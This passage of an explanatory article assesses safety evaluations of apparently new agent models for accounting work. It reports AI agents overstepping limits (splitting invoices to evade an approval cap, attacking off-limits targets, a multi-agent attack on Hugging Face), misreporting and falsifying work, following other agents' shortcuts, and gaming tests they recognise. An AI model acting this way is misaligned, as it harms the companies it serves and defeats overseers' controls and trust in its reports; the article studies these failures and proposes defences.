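A company can therefore protect itself without knowing Terra's exact failure rate. If Terra's account can enter invoices but can't change suppliers' bank details, the attack in the example fails even when the model follows the hidden line. A person can make any genuine change after calling the supplier on a number already on file. The attacker could still try to get Terra to enter a false amount, but comparing each invoice with the original order would catch many of these attempts.

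### Refused actions and warnings

Auto-review is an automatic check that can refuse an action before an agent carries it out. OpenAI tests whether a model accepts the refusal or looks for a way around it. For example, if Terra tries to approve a $12,000 invoice and the check refuses because the limit is $10,000, Terra should stop and report the refusal. Splitting the invoice into two $6,000 payments would keep each one under the limit but would defeat the limit's purpose.

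A similar test covers warnings that an agent is able to ignore. For example, the software may warn an agent that a folder contains the only copy of last year's accounts but still let it delete the folder. A model that does so to free up space has finished its task but done serious damage.

Terra's result of nearly 30% probably comes from one of these two tests, since OpenAI groups them under the heading "Obeying Restrictions" in Astra's system card. Wheatley describes the result as a loss of safety, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Terra did better, but whether Terra got worse, and by how much, can't be determined from the percentage alone.

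The number of violations in daily work depends mostly on how often a restriction gets in Terra's way. If this happened with one invoice in 1,000, Terra would meet 100 such restrictions in 100,000 invoices. At the rate in the simulations, it would violate about 30 of them. OpenAI's monitor would stop some of these attempts, and many of the others might be minor, but a company can't rely on Terra to obey every restriction.

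A check works better if the model can't get around it. In the example with the $10,000 limit, the accounting software could add up all payments to the same supplier on the same day, so splitting the invoice wouldn't keep the total under the limit.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests whether a model leaves an off-limits target alone when its task is very hard. The test is a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

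On 8 July, OpenAI started running agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on software. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the incident, tens of thousands of agents ran on several models. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

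OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat, using an internal service for downloading software packages. They learned from its records that other agents were working at the same time. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

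METR (2026), another organization that evaluates AI models, studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also warns that its investigation may have missed some of what the agents did, because the amount of material made it hard to find everything relevant.

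Only a small minority of the agents took part, and Redwood's account suggests that most of those that started looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. This makes the incident relevant to ordinary office work, where agents often get tasks they can't complete. For example, a supplier may be missing from the database, or a password may have expired. A persistent model could then create a new supplier record or search old emails for another password.

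### Leaving an off-limits target alone

The test that followed gave models a very difficult ExploitGym problem on which they could make progress by attacking something they were supposed to leave alone. The target was a honeypot, a decoy used only to test whether the model would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

The improvement is far too large to be luck, but 0% doesn't mean Astra would never do this. If a model failed none of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after publishing it, partly to clarify how the honeypot test relates to the model's training and to the incident. OpenAI also added that having no failures in a test doesn't show the model is reliable in other situations.

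The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports evidence of this problem from simulations in which Astra had to complete a cybersecurity test. Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets through software or services they depended on, which is known as a supply-chain attack, although nobody had asked it to. It did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

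AISI used another AI model to simulate the results of Astra's actions, so Astra did no real damage. AISI also switched off the classifiers that block such attacks in OpenAI's products. The simulations may differ from real systems in ways that affected Astra's behavior, but this should have been equally true for the older models. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that OpenAI trained Astra to leave one kind of target alone, and this training carried over only partly to other situations.

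OpenAI also gave Terra the honeypot test. Even a perfect score on it would be weak evidence of how Terra treats an approval limit in accounting software, given how often Terra went against restrictions in the other simulations.

### Messages from other agents

The agents in the Hugging Face incident did the most harm after they found each other. OpenAI has since tested whether models look for messages from other agents, and what they do when they find one by accident. Terra's 13.75% figure comes from the second kind of test.

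Such messages could become common in offices. Two companies' agents might exchange emails about an order, or several agents might leave notes in the same spreadsheet. If one agent writes that approval is taking too long and that the manager's login works better, Terra should ignore the suggestion. This could go wrong even if the other agent has no bad intentions, since it may just be passing on a shortcut it found.

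This resembles an indirect prompt injection, except that the message comes from another agent and may not be an attack. The 13.75% figure is higher than the old Terra's 3.32% for hidden instructions, but the two tests use different situations and probably count different things.

The figure could also be imprecise. It equals 11 cases out of 80, so OpenAI may have based it on as few as 80 runs, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 23%.

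Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving each agent its own folder and having the program pass on only the finished data, so that agents have nowhere to leave suggestions for each other.

### Reporting obstacles truthfully

An agent that can't finish a task should tell the user. For example, if the accounting software goes offline after Terra has entered 60 of 100 invoices, Terra should report that 40 are missing. If it reports that everything is done, the company may not discover the missing invoices until the suppliers complain.

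OpenAI tests this under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". One part of its Astra tests concerned deception about coding work, and another gave the model a broken search tool. In that situation, a model should admit that it couldn't look something up instead of presenting a guess as a search result. For the October update of Sol and Luna, OpenAI included a test called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that prevents the model from continuing. OpenAI kept that test for GPT-6.2 in November.

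False reports can do more damage than failed tasks because they also remove the user's reason to check. In routine work, a simple count can reveal the problem. If the company sent 100 invoices and the accounting software contains only 60 new entries, someone will notice the difference regardless of Terra's report. A report on a long research task is harder to check, because the only sign of a broken search tool may be a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

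### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in its most expensive tier, in September 2026 because tests found more overstepping and misreporting, so the Astra tier went from version 6 to 6.2.

It's unclear from the published figures why OpenAI considered Terra fit for release a month later. A model that goes against restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs also seems to have a problem with overstepping. OpenAI may have compared each model with its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard, so a decline from it would have been easy to see, while the old Terra may have set a lower one. But this fits poorly with Wheatley's view that the new Terra's abilities came with a loss of safety.

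Terra is also generally weaker than Astra, so it might do less harm when it oversteps. But OpenAI gave both models the same Critical rating for cybersecurity, which weakens this argument. Monitoring Terra's actions can't explain the decision either, because OpenAI could have monitored Astra in the same way.

Perhaps the cancelled model's problems were worse. Overstepping and misreporting are more dangerous together, because when a model breaks a rule and then hides it, the user has no chance to undo the damage. OpenAI would have to show both models' results on the same tests to settle the question.

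### How far to trust the tests

OpenAI designs, runs and grades most of these tests, and decides whether to release the model. It has a commercial interest in good results, but it also has reasons to be honest, because customers will notice if a model behaves much worse than its system card suggests. It did publish Terra's unflattering figures. The greater risk is probably that OpenAI will miss problems it doesn't already know to test for. AISI's simulations are valuable because they found a problem with Astra that OpenAI's honeypot test had missed.

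Comparisons between models can also mislead if the tests have changed. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Those are the results to compare with Terra's, not the ones from Astra's launch.

A more difficult problem is that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. According to Wheatley, OpenAI's researchers found evidence that Terra did. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This may be harmless, as when a student thinks about what an exam question requires. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" if the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure.

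OpenAI can count only the cases in which the model writes down thoughts about being tested, and the model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Astra's reasoning is also less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Terra's rate of nearly 30% could be too low or too high. It is often plausible that a model behaves better when it knows someone is watching, in which case Terra's real behavior would be worse than its scores. But a model that concludes the accounting system in front of it is fake may break a rule that it would follow in a real company, since nobody would lose any money.

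Tests based on real work are harder for a model to recognize as tests. OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation this large can also reveal rare problems. A problem that occurs once in 10,000 tasks should appear about five times in 54,000, but a test with 200 runs would miss it 98% of the time. A company that wants Terra to process 100,000 invoices without supervision would learn more from a large simulation like this than from a few tests that tempt the model to misbehave.
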